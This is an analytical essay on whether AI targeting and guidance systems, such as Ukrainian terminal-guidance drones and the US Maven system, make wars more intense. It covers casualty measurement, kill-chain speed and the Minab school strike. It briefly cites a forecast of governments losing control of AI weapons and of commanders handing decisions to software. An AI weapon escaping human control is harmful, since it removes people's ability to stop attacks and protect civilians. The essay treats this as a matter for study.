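# How Engineering for Speed, Reach and Durability in AI Weapons Affects the Intensity of War

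## The claim and the terms it uses

Military artificial intelligence is software that finds or ranks targets for armed forces, or that steers a weapon with little or no help from a pilot. Armed forces want it because they expect it to give them weapons that act faster, reach further in greater numbers, and keep working under attack. Some researchers think that weapons built this way make wars more intense and help them spread. Much of the combat experience so far comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine.

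The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian crew's attack one morning in 2025 on abandoned warehouses near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had picked up signs of an enemy drone team there. Russian jammers, which drown out the radio signal between pilot and drone, had already stopped two ordinary quadcopters sent by another pilot. The crew then sent a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which carried software that could finish an attack by itself. The pilot and his navigator compared the camera picture with a map, agreed on a building and handed control to the software. The drone lost its link to them on the way down, but it flew on and exploded against an outer wall. It is unclear whether it hurt anyone inside, though the pilot expected the Russians to move.

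The wider claim about such weapons has five steps. First, a military asks for speed, reach or durability. Second, engineers meet the request. Third, the military uses the weapon more often, further away or for longer. Fourth, the war grows more intense or spreads. Fifth, the rival copies the weapon or finds a counter to it, and the next request is more demanding.

Ukraine provides decent evidence for most of this, but very little for the most important link. Nataliia Kushnerska, head of the Ukrainian defence-technology cluster Brave1, told Janes, a defence publisher, and other media that AI-enabled systems were a pressing need. Jamming was a large part of the reason, since a Ukrainian official estimated in 2024 that most units flying small attack drones hit their targets only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Reuters: Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to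 help its drones hit targets*. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, responded with a module that takes over the last stretch of a drone's flight. According to The New York Times, early versions had a range of 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the module had a range of 2,000 metres and could also follow moving vehicles. By the end of that year, the company had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 modules.

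Russian specialists took apart a damaged Bumblebee and predicted that its uses would multiply. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of their own light attack drone, the Tyuvik, which resists jamming and homes on a target its operator has picked, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Jammers, which had once protected only the most valuable equipment, spread to trenches and ordinary vehicles. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, described an arms race and wanted progress on "every stage of autonomy".

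It is unclear whether any of this made the war more intense. The New York Times noted at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control remain far more common and cause most battlefield wounds. One company's 50,000 modules are also few compared with the several million drones the two countries produce each year, and not every module delivered leads to a hit.

### Intensity, speed, reach and durability

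Conflict intensity means the amount of harm and fighting in a war per unit of time. A war's total harm, area and length are separate quantities, and a weapon can increase one while reducing another. If one war kills twice as many people a month as another but lasts half as long, both wars kill the same number of people.

Speed means both the time from detecting a target to striking it and the number of strikes a force can make in a day. US forces using Maven, a targeting system, attacked 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 war with Iran. That count does not show how much of the pace came from software and how much from the available aircraft and missiles.

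Reach, or breadth, is how far away a force can use a weapon, how many it can use, and how many kinds of user can use it. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, said in an NPR report that Ukraine could launch hundreds of long-range drones into Russia almost daily (Michigan Public, 2026). Fewer drones will arrive than are launched.

Durability, or robustness, is how well a weapon or group of weapons keeps working under jamming, damage, loss of units or loss of contact. The Bumblebee at Borysivka is a small example because it still hit the building after losing contact.

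### Who chooses the target

Soldiers use the term kill chain for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. At Borysivka, a surveillance drone found the position, the crew identified a building and decided to attack it, software steered the final descent, and another drone filmed the outcome. Weapons and targeting systems differ mainly in which steps they leave to people.

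| Kind of system | Who or what chooses the target | What happens if the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted weapon | A person | The weapon usually crashes or misses |
| Weapon with terminal guidance | A person | Software completes the attack on the chosen target |
| Autonomous weapon | Software, after a person activates the weapon | The attack continues, because it needs no link |
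| Decision-support system | A person, often from a list that software has drawn up | The software steers no weapon; people carry out the strike by other means |

Most of the AI-equipped drones in Ukraine belong in the second row. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), quotes a pilot who struck what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and was sure he would have missed without the software. His drone locked on to the camera image of the target and could keep flying toward it after losing its connection to him. This is one pilot's account of one successful strike, but it explains why the software is appealing.

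Terminal guidance can also reduce human control, which here means a person's practical ability to understand, approve, limit and stop an attack. During a NORDA test with an unarmed drone, the pilot let the software steer the drone into a dive at a moving car and twice took back control just before impact, which he could do because his link held. The Borysivka crew approved their attack but then could no longer stop it.

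An autonomous weapon attacks without a person approving each strike. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in its account of the treaty talks that ended in November 2026. A drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may have involved such a weapon. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by the independent Russian news site Meduza (2026), Ukrainian experts and officials believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software then picked a final target there, such as a propane tank.

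The investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, which makes a remote pilot very unlikely. A drone that flies to a set point could also lack antennas, so the better evidence is the code, where the experts say they found the kinds of target the software had learned to recognise and attack. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Whether the software chose the target also depends on what "target" means, since a person chose the petrol station and the software apparently chose the tank.

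That ambiguity runs through many of the newer weapons. With the HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing, software proposes a target, the pilot confirms it, and the drone then flies on alone, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). This is still terminal guidance, because a person approves the choice. (It is also a useful check on the sales talk. On the day DW's reporter watched, the motor failed at the first attempt and cloud ended the mission, and the crew's commander said that the software could not recognise a target that was already destroyed.)

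Ukraine's long-range drones are harder to classify. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), a Ukrainian ministry says that operators fly these drones to a designated area, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. The ministry's wording leaves unclear whether "targeting" includes picking one truck out of several, which would make the weapon autonomous, or means homing in on an object that planners had already chosen, which would be terminal guidance. Barros is more direct about another Ukrainian drone, the Hornet. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, he credits it with selecting a Russian vehicle by itself, with no connection to its pilot. Pavlov and Hunder report Ukraine's stated position that a person must make every decision to strike. An assessor should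 therefore ask what a weapon can do after it loses its link to the operator, and rely less on its label.

Decision-support systems can blur the line between human and machine control, even when people are formally in charge. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe the Israeli system Lavender, which scores residents by how likely they seem to belong to an armed group. Officers set the score above which a person can become a target, but Grey and Segerie point out that operators with only seconds to check a suggestion tend to accept it.

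### Mines and ship guns

Armies wanted weapons that work without an operator long before AI. A landmine holds ground without a soldier or a radio link and can stay dangerous for years. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations tells the news agency AFP that mines of this kind can count as autonomous weapons, because the victim's own footstep sets them off.

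Navies turned to automation because crews had too little time to react to incoming missiles. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, and in that time a crew would have to notice it, identify it, aim and fire. Since the 1970s warships have carried radar-guided guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect and shoot at missiles that meet set criteria. The crew chooses these criteria beforehand because there is no time to make such judgements during an attack.

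Both forerunners respond to narrow triggers, one to a footstep and the other to a fast object approaching the ship. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that AI-enhanced drones can now adapt to their surroundings and attack a target that nobody chose in advance. This makes automation useful for attacks in areas where civilians also live, so the old pressures could have larger effects than they had at sea.

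### The 2023 forecast

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper for a general audience, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) forecast that superior weapons will allow more destruction in less time and so make war more severe. Remotely controlled weapons already spare the attacker's soldiers, but they need operators, and jamming can stop them. Autonomous weapons could avoid both limits. Leaders who no longer expect their soldiers to die would then find it easier to go to war.

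The paper also describes a feedback loop in which faster fighting leaves people too little time to absorb sensor data, so commanders hand more decisions to software, which speeds up the fighting again. Every government may find each step reasonable. In the paper's example, leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an AI weapon if they build it and a 99 per cent chance of losing the war if they do not, so they build it. If their rivals reason the same way, the combined result can be a catastrophe for everyone.

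The forecast about jamming has held up well, since the Ukrainian drones exist largely for the reason it gave. Grey and Segerie restate the argument two years later with more examples, relying for much of it on a 2024 paper about escalation by Simmons-Edler and colleagues. The claim that better weapons lead to worse wars has much less support. Hendrycks and colleagues cite virtual dogfights from 2020 in which an AI agent beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0, and they appeal to the general record of past weapons. But a simulated dogfight only measures flying skill. The 10 and 99 per cent figures are illustrations, not estimates. "More destruction in less time" describes a war's intensity, and a more intense war could do more or less harm in total.

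Grey and Segerie present, without endorsing, the opposing argument that precise weapons might kill fewer bystanders and fast ones might end a war sooner. They reply that speed can just as easily contribute to escalation. Logic alone can't settle the question, because both positions depend on what happens in actual wars.

### Five questions for an assessor

Someone who has to judge a weapons programme can test the claim with five questions, in this order.

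1. Has intensity risen? The answer needs a rate of harm or fighting over a stated period. A count of drones delivered will not do.
2. Which design goal contributed? One component can serve several. Terminal guidance defeats jamming, which is durability, and it also lets a drone strike beyond the point where hills or the curve of the earth block the radio signal, which is reach.
3. Would the war have been as bad without the weapon? Had the Bumblebee missed, the Ukrainians might have shelled the warehouses or left them alone, and the effect of the software is the difference between what happened and whichever of those they would have done.
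4. Does the weapon raise the risk of further war? A weapon that leaves the present war no worse can still make the next one easier to start.
5. Can the choice be undone? A government can cancel an order, but it cannot recall what a rival has learned from the wreckage. Many of the Ukrainian systems are also cheap enough for skilled programmers elsewhere to copy. Nazar Bigun, the physicist who co-founded NORDA and writes its attack software, told The New York Times: "I think we created the monster."

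## How to tell whether a weapon has made a war more intense

To judge whether a war has grown more intense, an assessor must first decide what to count, and every measure is incomplete. Deaths per day and strikes per day measure intensity, while the area under attack, the number of parties and the length of the war describe its spread and duration.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Deaths per day | Wounded people, wrecked homes and power stations, later deaths from hunger or disease |
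| Strikes per day | Whether the strikes hit anything, and how many people each one kills |
| Area under attack | How often each place comes under attack (one long-range drone a month can add a whole province) |
| Number of parties | How hard each party fights |
| Length | The pace of the fighting, since a long war can be a quiet one |

The US attacked 1,000 Iranian targets in a day, for instance, but we can't work out from that strike rate how many people died.

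### How researchers count

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group at Uppsala University in Sweden, counts deaths in armed conflicts. *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. UCDP classes a conflict as a war if it reaches 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year. A war that goes from 1,000 deaths a year to 90,000 stays in the same class, so the number of wars is a poor guide to intensity.

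Battle-related deaths include those of soldiers and of civilians killed in crossfire or when a bombardment of military targets misses. They exclude deaths from hunger and disease. They also exclude deaths in deliberate attacks on civilians alone, which UCDP counts separately as one-sided violence. If a drone destroys a power station and patients die in an unheated hospital, the count excludes their deaths.

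UCDP gives a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths for each conflict and year. When reports disagree and none is clearly more reliable, its researchers generally use the lower number as the best estimate. Pettersson thinks the true toll may exceed the high estimate but is very unlikely to be below the best one. UCDP revises its old figures every year.

The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED) counts events instead. Each event involves particular groups in one place on one day, and it counts even if nobody dies. When reports of deaths conflict, ACLED uses the most conservative one, and it records zero if there are no reports.

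According to ACLED's guide to its strike data (2026), all air and drone strikes by the same force on the same place on the same day count as one event, while strikes on different places count separately. If an army used to send five drones a day at a town and now sends fifty, the event count doesn't change. Strikes that accompany a ground battle are counted as part of the battle. ACLED records the number of munitions and the type of drone in a free-text note when its sources mention them, but it warns against using those notes to track trends. Event counts are therefore better for tracking where a war has spread than for measuring how heavy the bombardment has become.

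### The figures for 2025

According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), 65 conflicts in 2025 involved at least one state, the most in data going back to 1946. Rustad (2025) counted 61 for 2024 in *Conflict Trends*, a yearly review of UCDP data by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Thirteen of the 65 conflicts in 2025 were wars, the most since 1992, and eight were between states. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that about 244,600 people died in organised violence of every kind in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024.

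This rise came from one-sided violence, in which deaths went from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, according to *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026). That is an increase of about 62,000, while the overall total rose by only about 58,000, so deaths from all other organised violence fell slightly. Most of the extra deaths from one-sided violence came from Sudan, where a paramilitary force massacred civilians after it captured the city of El Fasher. Those killings have no obvious connection with AI weapons. Battle deaths in conflicts involving states came to about 153,000, which Rustad places below the figure for 2024.

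Revisions to the data can also mislead. *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025), UCDP's first account of 2024, reported almost 160,000 deaths in organised violence that year. UCDP has since raised the number to about 187,000. Comparing the new total for 2025 with the old one for 2024 would show a rise of 53 per cent, but the revised data show a rise of 31 per cent. UCDP has also lowered its count of conflicts in 2024, which was originally 61. Rustad writes that the 65 conflicts in 2025 were six more than in any earlier year, so the count for 2024 must now be 59 or fewer.

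Organisations also use different definitions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Global trends in armed conflict* records six conflicts between states in 2025, against UCDP's eight. The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research's *359 Conflicts Globally* records 28 wars, more than double UCDP's 13. The safest comparison is between two years in the same edition of one organisation's data.

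For Ukraine, the counts of deaths and of clashes point the same way. UCDP recorded at least 94,700 deaths in the war in 2025, or about 260 a day, which was roughly 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths in the world. Puresource News, in a report on the same release, gives 77,700 Russian and 14,000 Ukrainian personnel killed, with Russian losses up on the year before and Ukrainian losses fairly stable. The Kyiv Independent reports that ACLED counted 26,500 clashes in the first 11 months of 2025, 53 per cent more than in 2024. So the war did become more intense in 2025, mostly for the Russians. (ACLED still ranked Ukraine only 11th on its own index of conflict intensity. The index also takes into account how many armed groups are fighting, and Ukraine has few.)

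### A sum for total harm

Once intensity has risen, the next job is to find out which part of the fighting changed. A simple identity helps:

**Total harm = attacks per day × harm per attack × days, added up over all fronts.**

The identity is true by definition, as long as attacks per day and harm per attack are averages for the period. Each kind of harm needs its own calculation. Civilian and military deaths, for example, should be calculated separately because an accurate weapon may kill fewer bystanders but more soldiers per attack.

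Suppose an army makes 100 attacks a day on one front, and one civilian dies for every five attacks, or 20 a day. The army then receives a more precise weapon that halves the civilian deaths per attack. The weapon is cheap and commanders trust it, so they attack twice as often. Twenty civilians still die each day, even though each attack is less dangerous to them.

The table adds two more cases. All the numbers are invented.

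| Case | Attacks per day | Civilian deaths per attack | Civilian deaths per day | Civilian deaths in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weapon | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Precise weapon, attacks double | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Precise weapon, attacks rise by half | 150 | 0.1 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Precise weapon, attacks triple | 300 | 0.1 | 30 | 3,000 |

The new weapon is equally precise in every row, so the result depends on how often the army uses it. In general, the daily toll falls only if harm per attack shrinks by a larger factor than the number of attacks grows.

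A weapon's precision can lead to more attacks. A commander who would not shell a building next to a school may agree to send a drone through one of the building's windows. Even if a manufacturer has good evidence that its weapon kills fewer bystanders per strike, the total number of bystanders killed may not fall.

The length of the war and extra fronts can reverse the result again. If the army that tripled its attacks wins in 50 days, 1,500 civilians die, fewer than with the old weapon over 100 days. If the army that increased its attacks by only 50% fights for 200 days, 3,000 die. If that army's new weapon can also reach cities far behind the front line and kills ten civilians a day there, the daily toll rises from 15 to 25, above the old level.

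Real data rarely cover every term. Davies and colleagues warn that poor information makes the ratio of civilian to military deaths uncertain, which makes civilian harm per attack hard to measure. Military figures can be just as hard to use. In Kyiv Post's *Syrsky*, Major Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, reports more than 339,000 drone flights in December 2025 and 33,019 Russian personnel hit, or about one for every ten flights. He put November's confirmed Russian losses at 26,170. Both loss figures are one army's claims about its enemy. Even if they are accurate, an assessor would need the number of flights in November, and would have to exclude any flights made only for surveillance, to tell whether drones hit more people because they flew more or because each flight did more harm.

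### Drones' share of the losses in Ukraine

Many analysts and commanders credit drones with most of the losses in Ukraine, but their similar percentages are for different kinds of losses. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, credited drones with two-thirds of the Russian tanks, vehicles and other hardware destroyed in one year, according to RUSI. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's paper for the Australian Army, attributes to drones 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment and, separately, about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties. Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, also wrote of nearly 80 per cent, but Espreso's *Strike drones cause nearly 80% of battlefield losses* shows that he was counting people and equipment together.

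Headlines misstated what one of these figures measures. In late 2025 Oleksandr Syrskyi, as Ukraine's commander-in-chief, gave a figure of about 60 per cent. Vialko's *Drones account for 60% of Russian losses on front* reports him as speaking of strikes on Russian targets, although its headline calls them losses. The headline of UNN's *Unmanned systems account for up to 60% of enemy casualties* calls them casualties, but the article also reports him as speaking of targets hit. The number of targets hit doesn't measure casualties, because it includes strikes that hurt nobody, such as a hit on an empty dugout.

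At a briefing the following February, Syrskyi attributed about 60 per cent of "fire damage" to drones and the other 40 per cent to artillery, according to Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi*. UNITED24 Media reports the 60 per cent as a share of firepower used, which is yet another measure. Syrskyi added that every confirmed strike is verified. That should reduce double counting, though the army is still verifying its own strikes.

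Deaths can rise while casualties stay level, because casualties include both killed and wounded. President Volodymyr Zelensky has said that 62 per cent of Russian losses are now deaths, and an official told The Kyiv Independent that the share was roughly 35 per cent until 2025. If both figures are right, 1,000 casualties used to include about 350 deaths and now include 620, an increase of more than three-quarters.

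None of these percentages shows that losses rose. An army might cause 100 casualties a day, 10 with drones and 90 with artillery and other weapons, and a year later cause 70 with drones and 30 with everything else. The drones' share would have risen from 10 to 70 per cent while the total stayed at 100. The commentary in Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war* describes a similar case, with casualties "as high as ever" and drones now causing over 70 per cent of them.

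### What would have happened without the drones

Drones partly took over artillery's role. The Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), a Warsaw think tank, explains in *Game of drones* (2025) that Kyiv saw drones as a way to offset Russia's superior firepower, particularly its artillery. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones, said at an event recorded in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025) that drones were replacing shells where shells were absent or scarce. He estimated that in 2024 Ukraine used about 1.5 million drones and Russia up to 4 million.

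The drones probably still increased the number of Russians hit each day when shells were short, because Ukraine's alternative was a few shells and little else. If Ukraine had had all the shells it wanted, the drones might have added much less. Without the drones, a weaker Ukrainian defence might also have let Russian troops take more towns, with harms of a different kind. An assessor who reports an effect should therefore say what the army would have used instead.

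A large increase in drone use with a small increase in deaths would suggest that drones were mostly replacing other weapons. But the size of the increase in drone use is uncertain because estimates for 2024 differ. Molloy puts Ukraine's consumption at about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, a twentyfold rise. Bendett's figure of 1.5 million for 2024 averages 125,000 a month, which would make the rise about 60 per cent.

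Syrskyi claimed that 40 per cent more Russian soldiers died in 2025 than in 2024 (his total of 156,000 is about twice UCDP's). Drone numbers grew much faster than that by Molloy's figures, which suggests that drones largely replaced other weapons or that a great many of them hit nothing. By Bendett's figures, drones and deaths grew at fairly similar rates. Even then, heavier fighting could have caused the rise in drone use, because an army that faces more assaults will launch more drones.

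### Separating out the AI

None of this evidence separates the effect of AI from the effect of drones in general. UCDP's yearly file of battle deaths has no field for the weapon used, and the commanders' percentages combine guided and unguided drones.

The alternative to an AI-guided drone may also be another kind of drone. Kateryna Bondar, who studies the Ukrainian side of the drone war at CSIS, a Washington think tank, said at the same event as Bendett that Ukrainian developers had found a simpler answer to jamming than AI by flying drones on fibre-optic cables. Manufacturers claim ranges of up to 40 or 50 kilometres for these drones, although the cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives they can carry. Where a fibre-optic drone would have worked, AI's contribution to the war's intensity is only the difference between the effects of the two kinds of drone.

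Another approach is to compare wars in which armies had armed drones with wars in which they did not. This is hard because governments that are fighting, or expect to fight, have more reason to buy drones, so wars with drones could be deadlier even if the drones had no effect. Molloy also finds drones in 70 per cent of recent conflicts, so wars without them are becoming too rare to compare easily. She counts three countries with armed drones in 2010, more than 40 in 2024 and 118 today. The last increase is so steep that the counts probably use different definitions, which would distort any comparison based on them.

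Some research on AI and war does not try to measure this effect. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine how smaller wars could lead to great-power war, catastrophic terrorism or a loss of control over AI. They assume that AI contributes to the direct harm of those wars but do not estimate how much.

A comparison within one war would be more convincing. Some units receive guidance modules months before others, so a researcher could compare attacks per day and casualties per attack between early and late recipients, before and after the first deliveries. The comparison would fail if commanders gave the first modules to their best crews or to the most violent sectors, which they have good reason to do. It would be much stronger if production delays or a lottery determined which units got them first. The researcher would also have to monitor neighbouring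 sectors, because Russian units that moved there to avoid the new drones would shift some of the fighting.

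## Speed: finding, deciding and striking faster

Speed affects the number of attacks per day, the first term in the sum for total harm. The best-known attempt to raise that number with software is the Maven Smart System, the decision-support system that US forces used against Iran in 2026. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and may now have about 80,000, if Palantir's claims about the system's growth are right.

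### Where the time went

Finding targets used to be slow because cameras produced more pictures than people could look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images. Maven's image-recognition software scans the pictures first and draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

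In tests made public in 2024, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps helped to develop Maven, describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm got worse when the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The current version may do better, but these results show why the analyst's check matters.

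Analysts then had to combine what different sensors showed about the same place. Radar, drone video and intercepted signals often came in incompatible formats on separate computers, and some analysts worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven shows all the sources on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.

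Next, someone had to find a weapon for the target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to do this by moving information by hand between eight or nine systems. In Maven, a user selects a target and sees which aircraft or other weapons could hit it, with the distance, fuel and time each would need. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

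The system has included large language models, the technology behind chatbots, since late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can ask it to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. After an attack, it can go through the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite images, said the models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. The system has so far used Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon is replacing after a dispute with the company over how Claude may be used.

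An unnamed official at the same agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a fivefold gain. CSIS repeats the estimate without explaining which tasks it covers, and a tenfold gain in labelling pictures would be much less impressive than one in the whole kill chain.

Probasco reports that in military exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and that many regard as the most efficient in US military history. That would mean the same output with about one-hundredth of the people. But Probasco left out operational details because US forces still use the system, so outsiders can't check what "matched" means. The exercises also ended with live fire at practice targets, on a range where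 no civilians live.

### Why a faster step may not mean more strikes

The slowest step in a kill chain limits its output, as on a production line. Suppose a force can find 200 targets a day, review 300 and strike 250. It strikes 200 a day, because finding is the slowest step. If new software increases the number of targets found tenfold, to 2,000 a day, the number of strikes rises by only a quarter, to 250, because the force lacks the aircraft to strike more.

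If the force then acquires enough aircraft and munitions for 1,000 strikes a day, review becomes the bottleneck, at 300 a day. The commander can train more reviewers, give them less time for each target or let some targets through unchecked. Training takes months, but the other two options can take effect the same day. Faster search can therefore weaken human control without anyone deciding that it should.

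The time needed for a single strike is the sum of the times for all its steps. If finding a target and deciding to strike it take three hours and the missile flies for one, software that cuts the three hours to a minute reduces the total from four hours to just over one. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so it needs more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, however fast the software is. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has spoken of compressing a kill chain from hours to seconds. With a weapon like the Tomahawk, that can be true only of the steps done on a computer.

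Saving an hour matters a great deal if the target is a missile launcher that will drive away in 20 minutes, but much less if it is a building. For buildings, the main military benefit of speed is that planners can prepare more of them for attack by a given date.

### The pace of the strikes on Iran

US forces did not keep up the pace of 1,000 targets set on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Pigman reports a CSIS estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

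CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven, but it doesn't name the earlier campaign or test behind the comparison. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman how Maven had performed. The US had also chosen when to start the war, so it had time to plan and to move aircraft, ships and missiles into position, which would help any air force strike more on the first day.

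The pace of strikes later fell, but Maven presumably didn't get slower after the first day, so something else probably set the limit, such as the number of aircraft available, the stock of munitions or a shortage of targets worth hitting. To estimate how many of the first day's strikes depended on Maven, a researcher would need to know how many targets planners could have prepared without it, given the same aircraft and missiles. If they could have prepared 400, Maven made 600 further strikes possible; if 1,000, it saved a lot of staff time but added no strikes. Nobody outside the US government appears to have the information to make this estimate.

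### How long a person has to check a target

A force that attacks 1,000 targets in a day attacks one every 86 seconds on average, but it can spend longer than that on each target because a team can work on many at once. Twenty reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift provide 14,400 minutes of work, or about 14 minutes per target. Two thousand people on the same shifts could provide 24 hours of work per target.

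| Pace | Time between targets | Work per target with 20 people | Work per target with 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 a day | 4 minutes 14 seconds | 42 minutes | 71 hours |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 24 hours |
| 1,000 in one hour, with everyone on duty | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 2 hours |

The last row uses a goal that Probasco attributes to army leaders, who want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss.

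These calculations combine figures from different settings. The team of 20 comes from exercises, where its members did more than review targets. The 1,000 targets come from a real war, for which the US had far more than 20 people working and had prepared target lists before the first strikes. Some of those targets may have had hours of scrutiny. The calculations describe what a force would face if it tried to find and strike 1,000 new targets every day with the small staff that the software is supposed to make possible.

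The time needed to check a target depends on what it is. Fourteen minutes may be plenty for a radar that began transmitting that morning, but far too little to discover that a military building became a school years ago, particularly if the change is recorded only in another database.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawks hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

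The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military in 2026.

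A Bloomberg investigation, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives the fullest account of what happened next. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told the reporters that the site went into Maven with its old label, along with other potential targets, and came out as one of those recommended for the first day. The White House had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to settle the list. Maven did in several minutes much of the list-making that had taken staff hours in past conflicts. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on its AI and expected it to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they expected that.

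If these officials are right, AI played a part, though people made the original mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't show the system deciding by itself to attack a school. The retired US general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the data that goes into Maven and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

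In March, American officials told The New York Times that the strike was human error and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Human error may explain the wrong label, but that account leaves out the later failure to catch it. Technology could have contributed to that failure, because people who trust a system to spot old information have less reason to look for it themselves.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This intelligence is a possible source of error separate from the old label. The mission also concluded that the school building was the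 intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the US State Department rejected the findings.

The US might have hit the school even without Maven, since outdated records contributed to mistaken strikes before Maven existed. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases didn't show that the embassy had moved there.

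Speed makes such errors more frequent even if each strike is no more likely to be a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that one target in 2,000 is a civilian building with an old military label. A force making 100 strikes a day would hit such a building once every 20 days on average, while at 1,000 strikes a day it would hit one every two days. To keep these mistakes from becoming more frequent, the force would have to reduce the error rate in its target list tenfold, to one in 20,000.

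The inquiry's report could settle some of this, but senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of late October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force its release. Until the report comes out, the finding about over-reliance on AI depends on unnamed officials.

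### Whether faster tools leave more time for checking

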